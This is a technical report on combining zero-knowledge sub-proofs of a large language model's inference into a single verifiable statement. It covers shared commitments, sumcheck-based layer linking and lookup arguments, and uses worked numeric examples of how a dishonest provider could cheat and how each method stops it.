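# Combining zero-knowledge proofs of parts of a large model's inference into one proof

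## The statement to be proved and why it gets split

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A proof of inference is data that a model's operator sends with the model's output so that the recipient can check that the output came from a particular model. The technique belongs to the field of zero-knowledge machine learning. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses 27 representative studies from this field, published between June 2017 and August 2025.

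Such proofs are useful to clients because a hosted language model returns only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could change how that text is produced. The provider could send a request to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, round the weights to fewer bits than advertised, skip layers, shorten the prompt, or return a cached answer to a similar request. Each of these saves the provider money. A client who had the weights could rerun the model and compare, but companies with closed models don't release them. Special hardware can attest to the software it ran, but the client then has to trust the chip maker. A cryptographic proof lets the client check the computation without having the weights or trusting the chip maker.

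### The claim and its vocabulary

Write W for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x for the prompt, y for the reply, and F for the function that the model computes. The claim is then

y = F(W, x), for the same W that the provider fixed beforehand with a public commitment C_W.

If the model picks its words at random, F takes a seed r as a further input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed partly from a number the client supplies, so the server cannot choose it. F also has to be exact. Ordinary floating-point inference gives slightly different results depending on the software, the batch size and the order of additions, and one changed word choice alters everything after it. Most provers therefore use an integer model, a version of the network that uses only exactly defined integer arithmetic.

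A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner cannot change the data later. The simplest kind is a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives the example of a provider that publishes a hash of its parameters, then returns a proof with every result. Many systems instead use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with one value at the top, which lets the owner open a single piece of the data without disclosing the rest. Some commitments are also hiding, meaning that the short value reveals nothing about the data.

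Proof systems calculate in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Usually these are the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results that wrap round at p. Solberg's prime is slightly below 2^31, and a single sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, so the designer has to show that no value wraps at any step. A circuit is a computation written as equations over such a field. For example, the rule y = 2x + 3 becomes 2x + 3 − y = 0.

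Some of the values in these equations are public, and the private ones form the witness. Peng and colleagues give the general form of a provable statement: for this public input, there exists a witness that makes every equation equal zero. In a proof of inference, the public input consists of C_W, x and y, while the witness contains the weights and the activations, which are the network's intermediate values.

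A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting a verifier to accept a false statement, and that small chance is called the soundness error. For inference, soundness alone would show only that suitable weights exist, which is too weak a claim. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights share any given hash, and some of them may well produce a false reply, although nobody can find them. Designers therefore require that the prover hold a witness. Their security proofs formalize this with a knowledge extractor, an algorithm that could recover the witness from any prover that succeeds. Song adopts this stronger notion because the claim is about what the provider holds.

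Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Without it, each proof can leak a little information about the weights. Solberg, whose system lacks zero knowledge, calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight. Succinctness means the proof is short and checking it takes much less work than redoing the computation. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a succinct proof that the prover sends in a single message, and a zkSNARK is a SNARK that also has zero knowledge.

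Most of these systems are designed as interactive protocols. The prover commits to some values, and the verifier replies with a random challenge that the prover must answer. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the transcript, the ordered record of everything it has sent so far. The prover can't control the hash, but it can start again with different messages as often as its hardware allows. Solberg's bound therefore multiplies the error of a single attempt by the number of hashes the prover can compute. With an error of 2^−103 per attempt, a prover that can compute 2^64 hashes cheats successfully with probability at most about 2^−39.

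### Why provers divide the work

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and roughly 32 billion parameters. To prove its inference on a sequence of 4,096 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), Solberg's prover commits to about 1.17×10^11 field elements. About 3.4×10^10 of these are weights, and most of the rest are values computed while the model runs. At four bytes each, the elements would fill about 470 gigabytes, while the graphics card in Solberg's experiments has 96 gigabytes of memory.

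Much smaller models run into the same limit. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, estimates that a single circuit for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, would contain more than a billion constraints. Wang instead uses one circuit per layer, so the prover needs memory for only one layer at a time. For twelve equal layers, this cuts peak memory by a factor of twelve. At a width of 256 numbers per token, however, a whole layer needed more than the 64 GB of memory on Wang's machine, though each half fit when proved separately.

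A prover can divide the work and still produce a single proof. Anthropic's prover FlashProve handles a model of 400 billion parameters on one 80 GB graphics card with about 290 GB of host memory, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It streams the weights through the card in layer-sized segments and produces one proof per request.

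A second reason to split the statement is to save time. The model has to run in order because each layer needs the previous layer's output, but once all the activations exist, different machines can prove different layers at the same time. The gain depends on the hardware. Wang measured a speedup of only 2.66 times on a single processor, where the workers competed for the same cache. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 with the work spread over several machines. Spreading the work also reduces the memory each machine needs.

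The operations inside a layer also differ, so they suit different proof methods. Most of the arithmetic is in matrix products, for which provers often use sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random evaluation. For example, one of the large products in Qwen2.5-32B multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix, which takes about 580 billion multiplications. The two input matrices together have only about 160 million entries, and the sumcheck prover's work grows with the number of entries rather than the number of multiplications.

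Softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one, needs an exponential function. Normalization, which rescales a row of activations, needs a reciprocal square root. Neither function is easy to express as field equations, so provers put its values in a public table and show that each pair of input and output appears there. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries, and each lookup adds one constraint. The proof of a single layer therefore alternates between sumchecks and table lookups, and the two parts of the argument must be connected at every switch.

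A sub-proof is a proof that covers only one part of the computation. A boundary activation is the tensor, or array of numbers, that one part outputs and the next part takes as input.

### Two true proofs and a false reply

Take a model with two layers that handles one number at a time. The first layer computes h = 2x and the second computes y = h + 3. A client sends x = 5. An honest provider gets h = 10 and returns 13.

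A dishonest provider would like to return 7. It proves the first layer with h = 10 and the second with h = 4. Since h belongs to the witness, the client never sees it. What the client receives is a valid proof for each of these statements:

- There is an h₁ such that h₁ = 2 · 5.
- There is an h₂ such that 7 = h₂ + 3.

Both statements are true, so both proofs verify, but the reply is wrong. A smaller soundness error would not help, because soundness only rules out proofs of false statements. The client needed a proof that a single h satisfies both h = 2 · 5 and 7 = h + 3, and that statement is false. In logical notation, with ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and", ∃h (A(h) ∧ B(h)) implies ∃h₁ A(h₁) ∧ ∃h₂ B(h₂), but the converse does not hold.

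The provider could have returned any reply y and still produced both sub-proofs, because doubling 5 always gives some number and h₂ = y − 3 always satisfies the second layer.

The cheat takes hardly more effort in a real network. The provider runs the model on a different prompt x′, saves the activations after layer 32, and feeds them into layer 33 in place of those from x. The sub-proofs for layers 1 to 32 concern x, while those for layers 33 to 64 concern x′. Every layer ran correctly on the right weights, but the client gets the answer to x′ instead of x.

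One fix is to publish h, so that the client can see that 10 and 4 differ. But a client who knows that 5 went in and 10 came out can work out that the first layer's weight is 2. Larger weight matrices can be recovered in the same way, because enough pairs of inputs and outputs give a system of linear equations that determines the matrix. Publishing also takes a lot of data. For 4,096 tokens, one boundary activation of Qwen2.5-32B has about 21 million entries, or 63 MB at the 24 bits per entry that Solberg uses, and 64 layers bring the total to 4 GB.

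### What one statement demands

Sub-proofs amount to the claim y = F(W, x) only if they meet several conditions together.

- Neighbouring parts must use the same boundary activations. The reply of 7 came from breaking this rule.
- Every part must use the weights under C_W. Suppose that the 3 in the second layer is a hidden weight. A provider free to choose it can keep h = 10, set the weight to −3 and return 7 again, this time with matching activations. Wang supplies the same weight commitment to every layer's circuit, and each circuit checks its own weights against it.
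- The parts must come in the right order with the right wiring. With the two layers swapped, the toy model returns 16. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, is also more than a chain: residual connections carry a block's input past it and add it to the output, so one tensor feeds several places, and each generated token becomes input for the next. Song gives every tensor that crosses between blocks a fixed address, which leaves the prover no choice about what goes where.
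- Nothing may be missing. A provider that skips the second layer returns 10. Wang offers a way to check only the most sensitive layers, as an economy, and warns that full soundness still requires checking all of them. The end of the reply matters too. Solberg writes the stopping rule into the statement: the reply ends with a stop token or at the length limit, and no stop token comes earlier. Without that rule every beginning of a valid reply would be valid as well, and a server could cut its answers short.
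- The proof must stay short when the model has many layers or the reply is long.
- The intermediate values must stay hidden along with the weights, since the one gives away the other.

Linking ensures that the parts agree on activations and weights, are in the right order, and leave no gaps. Compression makes the resulting proof short. The phrase "one proof" suggests both, but a system can have either without the other, so this report uses the two terms separately.

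Wang's proofs are linked but only partly compressed. Each is small, but together they take about 83 KB for a twelve-layer model, and each further layer adds roughly 7 KB. Solberg links all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in a single transcript, and the resulting proof is 134.8 MiB. Hiding weights and activations from the verifier is a separate property, which Wang's design has and Solberg's lacks.

Compression without linking is the more dangerous combination because the result looks complete. A recursive proof shows that a verifier accepted one or more earlier proofs. The verifier accepts both sub-proofs for the reply of 7, so a recursive proof system can turn them into one short, valid proof even though the client's answer is wrong. Folding, which merges several claims into one claim of the same size before anyone proves them, has the same limit, since two true claims about different values of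 h fold into another true claim. With either method, the combined statement has to include the equation h₁ = h₂ or a check that both sub-proofs refer to the same binding commitment to h.

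## Linking sub-proofs through shared commitments

The client accepted the false reply of 7 because each sub-proof could use its own private value of h. Suppose the provider must now publish a commitment B to h, and each sub-proof must show that its h is the value inside B. The first layer's proof works only if B contains 10, and the proof of the false reply works only if B contains 4. B can't contain both, so the provider can't complete both proofs. When both proofs do verify, the client learns that they used the same h without learning its value.

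Cryptographers call this method commit-and-prove. A prover commits to some data once and then proves several statements about it. *Geppetto* (Costello, Fournet and colleagues, 2015) uses the method to split up large programs. To prove that a program computed F₁(F₀(u)), the prover sends one proof for F₀, one for F₁, and a short digest of the value that passes between them. The verifier checks both proofs against the same digest. A loop then needs only one small circuit, with a separate proof for each pass. LegoSNARK (Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, 2019) generalizes the method into a framework for building large proofs out of smaller ones. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) applies it to neural networks. The prover commits to each layer's output and then proves the layer's computation against that commitment.

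### NanoZK step by step

Wang's NanoZK divides a model with L transformer blocks into L + 2 parts. Part 0 is the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. Parts 1 to L are the blocks, and part L + 1 is the output head, which turns the last activation into the model's output. Here h_ℓ denotes the activation that part ℓ produces.

The commitments use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but no practical method on ordinary computers recovers the multiplier from the result. This is the discrete logarithm problem. The system fixes a public point G_i for each entry of the activation and one further point U. To commit to an activation with entries a₁, a₂, and so on, the prover picks a random number r_ℓ and computes

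B_ℓ = a₁·G₁ + a₂·G₂ + … + r_ℓ·U.

This construction is a Pedersen commitment. B_ℓ is a single 33-byte point, however large the activation is. The random term makes every point equally likely, so B_ℓ reveals nothing about the activation. If B_ℓ were a plain hash instead, a client who suspected that the provider was running some open-weight model could check by computing that model's activations for the prompt and comparing the hashes.

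B_ℓ also binds the prover. Someone who knew two different activations for the same B_ℓ could subtract one expression from the other and get an equation between the public points. Finding such an equation is as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem.

The prover then works as follows:

1. It runs the model and keeps every activation.
2. It commits to each one, which gives B_0 to B_(L+1).
3. It computes a chain of hashes, c_ℓ = SHA-256(c_(ℓ−1) ‖ B_ℓ ‖ ℓ), where ‖ joins the data end to end and the chain starts from a fixed value.
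4. It proves each part separately, in any order or all at once. Proof ℓ has the public inputs C_W, B_(ℓ−1), B_ℓ and ℓ. It shows that the prover knows activations that open the two commitments and weights for part ℓ that belong to the Merkle root C_W, and that these weights turn the first activation into the second.

The client compares C_W with the commitment that the provider announced, recomputes the hash chain and verifies every proof. It checks the prompt x through the embedding proof, which takes x as a public input. For the reply y, the provider reveals r_(L+1), which the client uses to compute the commitment to y and compare it with B_(L+1).

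Proofs ℓ and ℓ + 1 are linked by B_ℓ, which is the output commitment in the first and the input commitment in the second. The client supplies the same point to both checks, so neighbouring parts would have to agree even without the hash chain. The chain adds a single 32-byte value that fixes the whole list of commitments in order.

Wang computes the chain outside the circuits because each SHA-256 evaluation inside one would add about 25,000 constraints. Hashing whole activations would take far more, since SHA-256 repeats its work for every 64-byte block of input. For 128 tokens, a GPT-2 Small activation has 98,304 entries. At 16 bits each, they fill 3,072 blocks, which would require about 77 million constraints. Each circuit would have to hash both its input and its output, so twelve layers would need about 1.8 billion constraints for hashing alone, which is on the order of Wang's estimate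 for the entire model. Costello and colleagues made the same comparison a decade earlier and found that hashing added tens or hundreds of equations for each shared value, while their method added one.

Keeping the hash outside the circuits is safe only because the circuits open B_ℓ. The simplified description in the main text of Wang's paper defines c_ℓ as the hash of h_ℓ and passes it to circuits that do no hashing. An implementation that followed only this description would leave the proofs unlinked, because a circuit that never computes the hash can't check it. The provider could attach the same hash to h = 10 in one proof and h = 4 in the other. The formal version in the appendix instead hashes the public commitment, and each circuit proves that its private activation opens that commitment.

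This scheme works less well for weights. Checking data against a Merkle root requires computing hashes, and because the weights are private, the circuit has to do this. Weights therefore bring back some of the overhead that NanoZK avoids for activations, unless the tree uses a hash function designed for circuits. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the prover instead commits to the weights once, when the provider registers the model, using the same kind of commitment as for activations. Each later proof opens those stored commitments directly.

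### Why the linked proofs add up to one statement

Suppose a provider gets a complete set of NanoZK proofs accepted. The security argument runs the knowledge extractor on each proof. Proofs ℓ and ℓ + 1 each yield an activation that opens B_ℓ. If the two activations differed, someone would have opened one commitment in two ways, which the discrete logarithm assumption rules out, so they must be equal. Similarly, two different sets of weights under one C_W would give a hash collision. The recovered activations therefore form one continuous run of the committed model from x to y, with every step correct.

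The argument fails if any single proof, commitment or hash fails, so the probabilities add up over the L + 2 parts:

total error ≤ (L + 2) · (ε_proof + ε_bind + ε_hash).

Wang sets each of the three errors at 2^−128. For L = 32 there are 34 parts and therefore 102 error terms, which add up to about 3 × 10^−37. For twelve layers the formula gives about 1.2 × 10^−37, although the appendix gives the same 3 × 10^−37. Splitting the proof reduces security only slightly, since going from one part to 34 multiplies the error by 34, a loss of about five bits of security.

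The bound assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute on Pallas, the curve NanoZK uses. A large quantum computer would break this assumption. The bound also assumes that SHA-256 collisions are infeasible to find and that the underlying proof system, Halo2, has a working extractor. The figure of 2^−128 is a conventional value for these assumptions and doesn't come from the proof.

Each circuit must also compute exactly what its layer computes. The formula has no error term for this assumption, though a programming mistake is far more likely than a broken elliptic curve. In Lim and Yong's prototype, for example, the normalization check accepts a range of values around the correct one, and they haven't proved that every value in the range leads to the same tokens. If a prover picks a convenient value from that range, the shared commitment passes it on to the next layer.

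Lim and Yong's prototype also shows why the commitments must be binding. It uses KZG commitments, which need public parameters made from a secret number that everyone who knows it must then delete. Lim and Yong generated test parameters locally for their measurements, and they warn that these are not secure against whoever generated them. A provider that knew the secret could open the same commitment as 10 in the first proof and as 4 in the second, and the cheat would work again. NanoZK's commitments don't need such a secret.

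### Splitting by layer, token and operator

Commitments can also link sumcheck-based proofs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al., 2025) proves a whole GPT-2 inference in one such proof and reports a proving time under 25 seconds and a proof size of 101 KB. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) reran that prover on a 192-core machine and found that it got no faster beyond 16 threads, because the threads spent their time waiting for memory. The Fiat–Shamir transform also limits parallel work, because a layer's proof can't start until the transcript contains the proofs of the preceding layers. zkComposer cuts the model into parts with separate transcripts, so the prover can work on all parts at the same time once the boundary commitments exist.

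Here the prover encodes each tensor as a polynomial and commits to the polynomial. For example, a tensor with the entries 10 and 6 becomes V(t) = 10 − 4t, which equals 10 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the value of V at a random point that the verifier chooses, along with evidence that the value is correct. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so checking one random point is almost certain to expose a difference anywhere in the tensor.

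In zkComposer, the prover commits once to the polynomial of each boundary activation. The sub-proof for the earlier part opens this commitment at one random point to check its output, and the sub-proof for the later part opens it at another random point to check its input. Because both sub-proofs use the same commitment, the prover does not need to prove separately that the output and input are equal.

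Two openings leak information. In the small example, V(2) = 2 and V(3) = −2 reveal that the entries are 10 and 6. The prover therefore commits to V(t) + t(1 − t)·R(t), where R is a random polynomial. The added term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the entries stay the same, while the values at all other points become random. R needs enough random coefficients to cover every opening. For a boundary between two parts, the verifier sees three related values and R has seven coefficients. If four to nine sub-proofs share the commitment, R has ten. The public architecture determines the number of openings, so the prover can choose R in advance.

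LegoSNARK's linking tools prove that two commitments contain the same polynomial. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that they didn't simply use these tools because, in most systems for neural networks, each sub-proof masks its polynomials with its own random terms, so the polynomials differ even when the underlying tensors are equal. Sharing one masked commitment avoids the problem.

They measured the following results for GPT-2, with all 192 cores in use:

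| Tokens | Parts | Proving time | Speedup over zkGPT | Total proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 (zkGPT) | 147.7 s | 1 | 109 KB | 0.33 s |
| 64 | 12 groups of layers | 30.6 s | 4.83 | 269 KB | 0.27 s |
| 256 | 12 groups of layers | 100.4 s | 6.03 | 336 KB | 0.35 s |
| 256 | 12 groups of layers × 4 of tokens | 88.5 s | 6.84 | 2,059 KB | 2.89 s |
| 256 | 12 groups of layers × 8 of tokens | 110.9 s | 5.45 | 3,950 KB | 2.43 s |

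The best speedup, 6.84 times, is a poor trade-off. Compared with splitting by layers alone, it saves 12 seconds of proving, but the proof is six times as large and takes eight times as long to check. The baseline, zkGPT, took about six times as long in this rerun as Qu and colleagues reported, so the table shows the benefit of splitting on one machine but doesn't establish that zkComposer is the fastest GPT-2 prover.

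The memory savings are more convincing. When the prover makes the twelve sub-proofs one after another, peak memory for 256 tokens falls from 532 GB to 66 GB, but proving takes 1.4 times as long as with zkGPT.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model more finely, into reusable operators that each have their own non-interactive zero-knowledge proof. An engineer can then assemble a proof for a new architecture from existing pieces. But a transformer block contains many operators, so this approach needs a link at every boundary between them, whereas NanoZK's formal protocol has no boundaries inside a block.

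### Links that are easy to forget

A chain of commitments from each layer to the next does not bind values that reach a layer by another route, most obviously through a residual connection. If the toy model's second layer is changed to y = h + x, where x is the original input, the correct output for x = 5 is 15. But if the two sub-proofs share a commitment to h and the second has its own private copy of x, the provider can set that copy to −3 and return 7.

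NanoZK's formal protocol avoids this by placing both residual additions of a block inside one circuit. But the size figures in Wang's paper count two sub-proofs per block, one for attention and one for the MLP, the pair of large matrix products that follows attention. The activation between the two halves then also needs a commitment, which the formal theorem doesn't cover because it has one proof per block. Lim and Yong cut the model right after each residual addition. The sum is then the only activation the next part needs from earlier layers, so one commitment is enough. When a residual connection crosses several parts, zkComposer opens the same commitment in each part that uses it and enlarges the mask to match.

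zkComposer's formal statement includes the query and the reply, but no previously published commitment to the weights. The prover commits to the weights within each sub-proof, so a client who cares which model ran must compare those commitments with registered ones. Masking complicates this comparison. If the provider masks the weights afresh for every reply, the commitments differ each time. If it reuses one masked commitment, each reply adds more openings, which eventually exceed the fixed number the mask was designed for. Sanjaya and colleagues say a provider could combine their system with Artemis, which proves that the weights match an outside commitment.

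Some models also use the same weights in two places. GPT-2, for instance, uses one matrix for both its embedding and its output head. zkComposer sends shared weights along with the boundary activation from the first part that uses them.

The commitments also don't fix position by themselves. Transformer blocks have the same shape, so one circuit can serve for all of them, and a proof of layer 5 could be accepted as a proof of layer 6. NanoZK prevents this by making the layer number ℓ a public input that also determines which weights the circuit must use. A sub-proof that starts in the middle of a prompt must also number its tokens correctly. Lim and Yong say a model's public registration must fix the position rules, along with the tokenizer, the normalization parameters and the rule for choosing the next token. Otherwise, a provider could change these and produce a different reply even with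 the right weights.

Splitting by tokens adds further links inside every layer. For each token, attention computes a key vector and a value vector, which providers normally cache and all later tokens read. A provider that could swap the cache could answer as if the earlier text had been different, even though every later token went through the right layers. In zkComposer, the prover therefore commits to each token group's keys and values, then opens those commitments in the proofs for later groups. With four groups, the first group's cache goes to three later groups, the second's to two and the third's to one, which makes six links in each layer. Similarly, when a chat service keeps its cache between messages, the proof of the second reply has to refer to the cache covered by the proof of the first.

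### When the commitments don't match

A client can compare two commitments only if both sub-proofs compute them the same way. Costello and colleagues ran into this problem within a single proof system, where a variable's digest depends on the equations in which the variable appears. The output of F₀ and the input of F₁ appear in different equations, so their digests differ even when their values are equal.

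The solution adds a shared variable ẑ and the equation z₀ + z₁ = ẑ, where z₀ is the output of F₀ and z₁ is the input of F₁. While the prover works on either F₀ or F₁, every variable of the other must be zero, so the equation becomes z₀ = ẑ for F₀ and z₁ = ẑ for F₁. Both proofs can then use the digest of ẑ.

Sub-proofs are harder to link when they use different fields. NanoZK's field has about 2^255 elements, for example, while Solberg's has slightly fewer than 2^31. With fields of 7 and 11 elements, the number 10 exists in the larger field but wraps round to 3 in the smaller one, so a check that compared only remainders modulo 7 would accept 3 in place of 10. Negative numbers also differ: −3 becomes 4 in the smaller field and 8 in the larger one. A sound link between fields has to prove that both sides represent the same ordinary integer, and that this integer is small enough not to wrap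 in either field.

Hashing the activation inside both circuits would also work, because any circuit can represent the bits that a hash function reads. But this again requires 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. The overhead of linking proofs can cancel out the gain from using one proof system for matrix products and another for softmax. The systems described above use one field and one commitment scheme for all their parts.

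### What the set of sub-proofs reveals

Zero knowledge hides the weights and activations, but the client still sees the number of sub-proofs and needs to know the circuit for each one. The circuits reveal the number of layers, their widths and their operations. The number of times a commitment is opened shows where the residual connections go, and the number of token groups reveals the text's approximate length.

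Sanjaya and colleagues assume that the architecture is public, which makes most of this harmless. Wang argues that sub-proofs of nearly constant size don't reveal the architecture. Their size alone may not reveal it, but the client has to know the size of an attention proof's circuit to verify the proof, and the circuit's size depends on the model's width.

The shape could even reveal something about private activations. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the activations determine which ones. If the provider made a separate sub-proof for each sub-network it used, the client could see which ones were chosen. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, treat architecture privacy as a separate goal, alongside zero knowledge and succinctness.

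### How the cost grows with the model

The size of the bundle is not a major problem at GPT-2's depth. Each NanoZK sub-proof is 3.2 to 3.7 KB, and the total for twelve layers is roughly 83 KB, less than zkGPT's single proof. At the same size per layer, a model with 80 layers would need about 550 KB.

Checking time is a bigger obstacle. Verifying the MLP half of a layer takes about 22 milliseconds at every width Wang tested, but verifying the attention half takes 13 milliseconds at width 16 and 3.4 seconds at width 256. The attention circuit grows 256-fold between those widths and its checking time grows 261-fold, so the verifier's work is roughly proportional to circuit size. For twelve layers at width 256 or below, Wang measured a checking time of 41 seconds on one thread and 4 seconds on twelve. Sanjaya and colleagues generated a GPT-2 response in under a tenth of a second, though on a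 much larger machine. The proofs are still useful to a client without the weights, but checking them is no faster than running the computation they cover.

The complete blocks measured were also much smaller than GPT-2's. Proving one took 6.1 seconds at width 16 and 94.2 seconds at width 128, the largest tested width at which a whole block fit in memory. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, Wang projects that proving each block would take 68 seconds on a graphics card and that a single-threaded client would need about six minutes to check all twelve layers. An earlier workshop abstract by Wang gave 43 seconds, 6.9 KB and 23 milliseconds for "GPT-2 scale transformers". In the later paper, 43 seconds is the time to set up and prove the MLP half of one layer, and 6.9 KB is the size for one layer.

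Larger models have more parts, and the parts are larger. Lim and Yong divide TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, into 47 parts and Llama-2-70B into 163. For the larger model, they committed to every boundary but proved only five parts, and the result was 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to verify. Shared commitments tie separate proofs to one computation, but the client still has to download and check every proof. To avoid that, the prover must compress the bundle or merge the claims before proving them.

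## Linking layers inside one interactive proof

A prover can also run a single interactive protocol over the whole model, from the reply back to the prompt, instead of bundling separate proofs. At each layer, the protocol replaces a claim about the layer's output with a claim about its input, which it then checks at the preceding layer. The idea goes back to a protocol for circuits, now called GKR, that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008.

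### A matrix product in numbers

Suppose that a layer multiplies an activation matrix H by a weight matrix W to get H′ = H·W. Sumcheck works on polynomials, so the protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial. For a 2 × 2 matrix M with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

M̃(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b)·M₀₀ + (1 − a)b·M₀₁ + a(1 − b)·M₁₀ + ab·M₁₁.

If a and b are each 0 or 1, three of the terms vanish, and M̃(a, b) is the entry in row a and column b. For other values of a and b, M̃(a, b) combines all four entries. A larger matrix has a polynomial of the same kind, with one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.

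Let H have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product H′ has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). The client knows H′ but neither H nor W. This example uses ordinary integers and small challenges, whereas a real protocol calculates in a finite field and draws its challenges from a very large set. For the sumchecks inside Solberg's system, Sable, that set has about 2^124 values.

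1. The verifier picks a random point, say a = 3 and b = 2, and computes H̃′(3, 2) = 2·4 − 4·10 − 3·10 + 6·20 = 58.
2. By the rule for multiplying matrices, this number must equal H̃(3, 0)·W̃(0, 2) + H̃(3, 1)·W̃(1, 2). The prover knows that this sum is 7·(−2) + 8·9 = 58, but the verifier can't compute it.
3. The prover replaces the index that runs over 0 and 1 with a variable t and sends the polynomial g(t) = H̃(3, t)·W̃(t, 2) = (7 + t)(11t − 2) = 11t² + 75t − 14. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −14 + 72 = 58.
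4. The verifier picks a random value for t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 462.
5. The prover sends the two factors, H̃(3, 4) = 11 and W̃(4, 2) = 42. The verifier checks that 11 · 42 = 462.

The claim about the output has become one claim about the activations, H̃(3, 4) = 11, and one about the weights, W̃(4, 2) = 42. The prover proves the claim about the weights by opening the public weight commitment at (4, 2). The claim about H becomes the output claim for the layer that produced H.

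Sumcheck takes one round for each binary digit of the index in the sum, so larger matrices need more rounds. The large product in Qwen2.5-32B has an inner dimension of 5,120, so its index needs 13 binary digits and its sumcheck takes 13 rounds. In those rounds, the prover sends 13 quadratic polynomials with 39 coefficients in total, while the product's output has 113 million entries.

### Passing the claim to the preceding layer

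Suppose an earlier layer computed H = X·V, where X is the public input, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and V is a second weight matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). The prover must now justify H̃(3, 4) = 11. It sends the polynomial (1 + 2t)(5 − 3t) = 5 + 7t − 6t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 6, which add up to 11. The verifier picks t = 2 and gets −5, which should equal the product of X̃(3, 2) and Ṽ(2, 4). The verifier computes X̃(3, 2) = 5 from the public input, and the prover shows that Ṽ(2, 4) = −1 by opening the weight commitment. No claims remain, so the proof is complete.

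A dishonest provider might instead feed the second layer activations from a different prompt, such as the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 5). The client then receives an output with rows (4, 10) and (11, 25). The second layer's sumcheck passes because the multiplication is correct, but it leaves the claim H̃(3, 4) = 23. The provider then has to prove this claim for the first layer, where the public input and the committed weights give 11.

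The provider could try the polynomial 11 + 7t − 6t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. At t = 2 it gives 1, but the product of the two factors is −5, so the check fails. A better-chosen false polynomial could agree with the true one at two values of t at most, because both are quadratic. The provider would pass the check only if the random challenge were one of those two values. With 2^124 possible challenges, the probability of that is about 2^−123.

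Solberg calls a transcript "doomed" if it contains a false claim. Except with tiny probability, each later step turns a false claim into another false claim. The last claims concern public data and committed values, so the verifier can check them and catch any that are false. The layers are therefore linked without a separate equality check. There is no second copy of H that the provider could set to a different value.

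A residual connection sends the same tensor to several later steps, and each step produces a claim about it, usually at a different point. The verifier multiplies each claim by a random number and adds the results. One more sumcheck then reduces the total to a claim at a single point. Sable collects the claims on a tensor until every step that reads it has run, then opens the tensor's commitment. A programmer can still break the link by writing a verifier that drops one of the claims, but a connection is harder to overlook when each use of a tensor produces a claim that must be checked.

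Linking generated tokens takes less work. The client already has the reply, so the prover can run the model once over the prompt and reply together instead of generating the reply again token by token. If the model uses integer arithmetic and each position depends only on earlier ones, this single pass gives exactly the same scores. The proof then shows that each token of the reply follows from the scores at the position before it.

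The plain version of this protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because each opened value, such as W̃(4, 2) = 42, gives the client a linear equation in the weights. A zero-knowledge version masks the committed data, as zkComposer does, and adds random polynomials to the sumcheck messages.

### Rounding and table lookups

Claims pass easily through additions and multiplications, but an integer model also rounds its results and applies functions such as the exponential. For these steps, the prover commits to the result and uses a lookup to show that it is correct. For example, to show that 37 divided by 8 and rounded down is 4, the prover commits to 4 and shows that the remainder, 37 − 8·4 = 5, appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. When a table holds pairs, like the one for the exponential, each pair is merged into a single number using random multipliers from the verifier.

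Many recent systems use a lookup method called LogUp. Suppose that the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and that the prover looks up 1, 4 and 4. The prover commits to the number of times it used each table entry, which is 0, 1, 2 and 0. The verifier then tests the equation

1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) = 1/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4)

at a random Z. If the prover had looked up a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no set of counts could produce that term on the right.

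To add up a long list of fractions, the prover combines them in pairs with the rule n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁) and repeats this on the results until one fraction is left. These steps form a tree that contains only additions and multiplications. The proof reduces a claim about the final fraction, layer by layer, to claims about the original list, just as it does for the layers of the model, and ends with claims about committed values.

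LogUp can fail when a proof makes at least as many lookups as the field has elements, which can happen with large models. In a field with seven elements, seven copies of 1/(Z − 5) add up to zero, so a prover could look up 5 seven times without detection even if 5 isn't in the table. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, and its proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into 103 chunks, each with its own counts and with fewer lookups than the field has elements.

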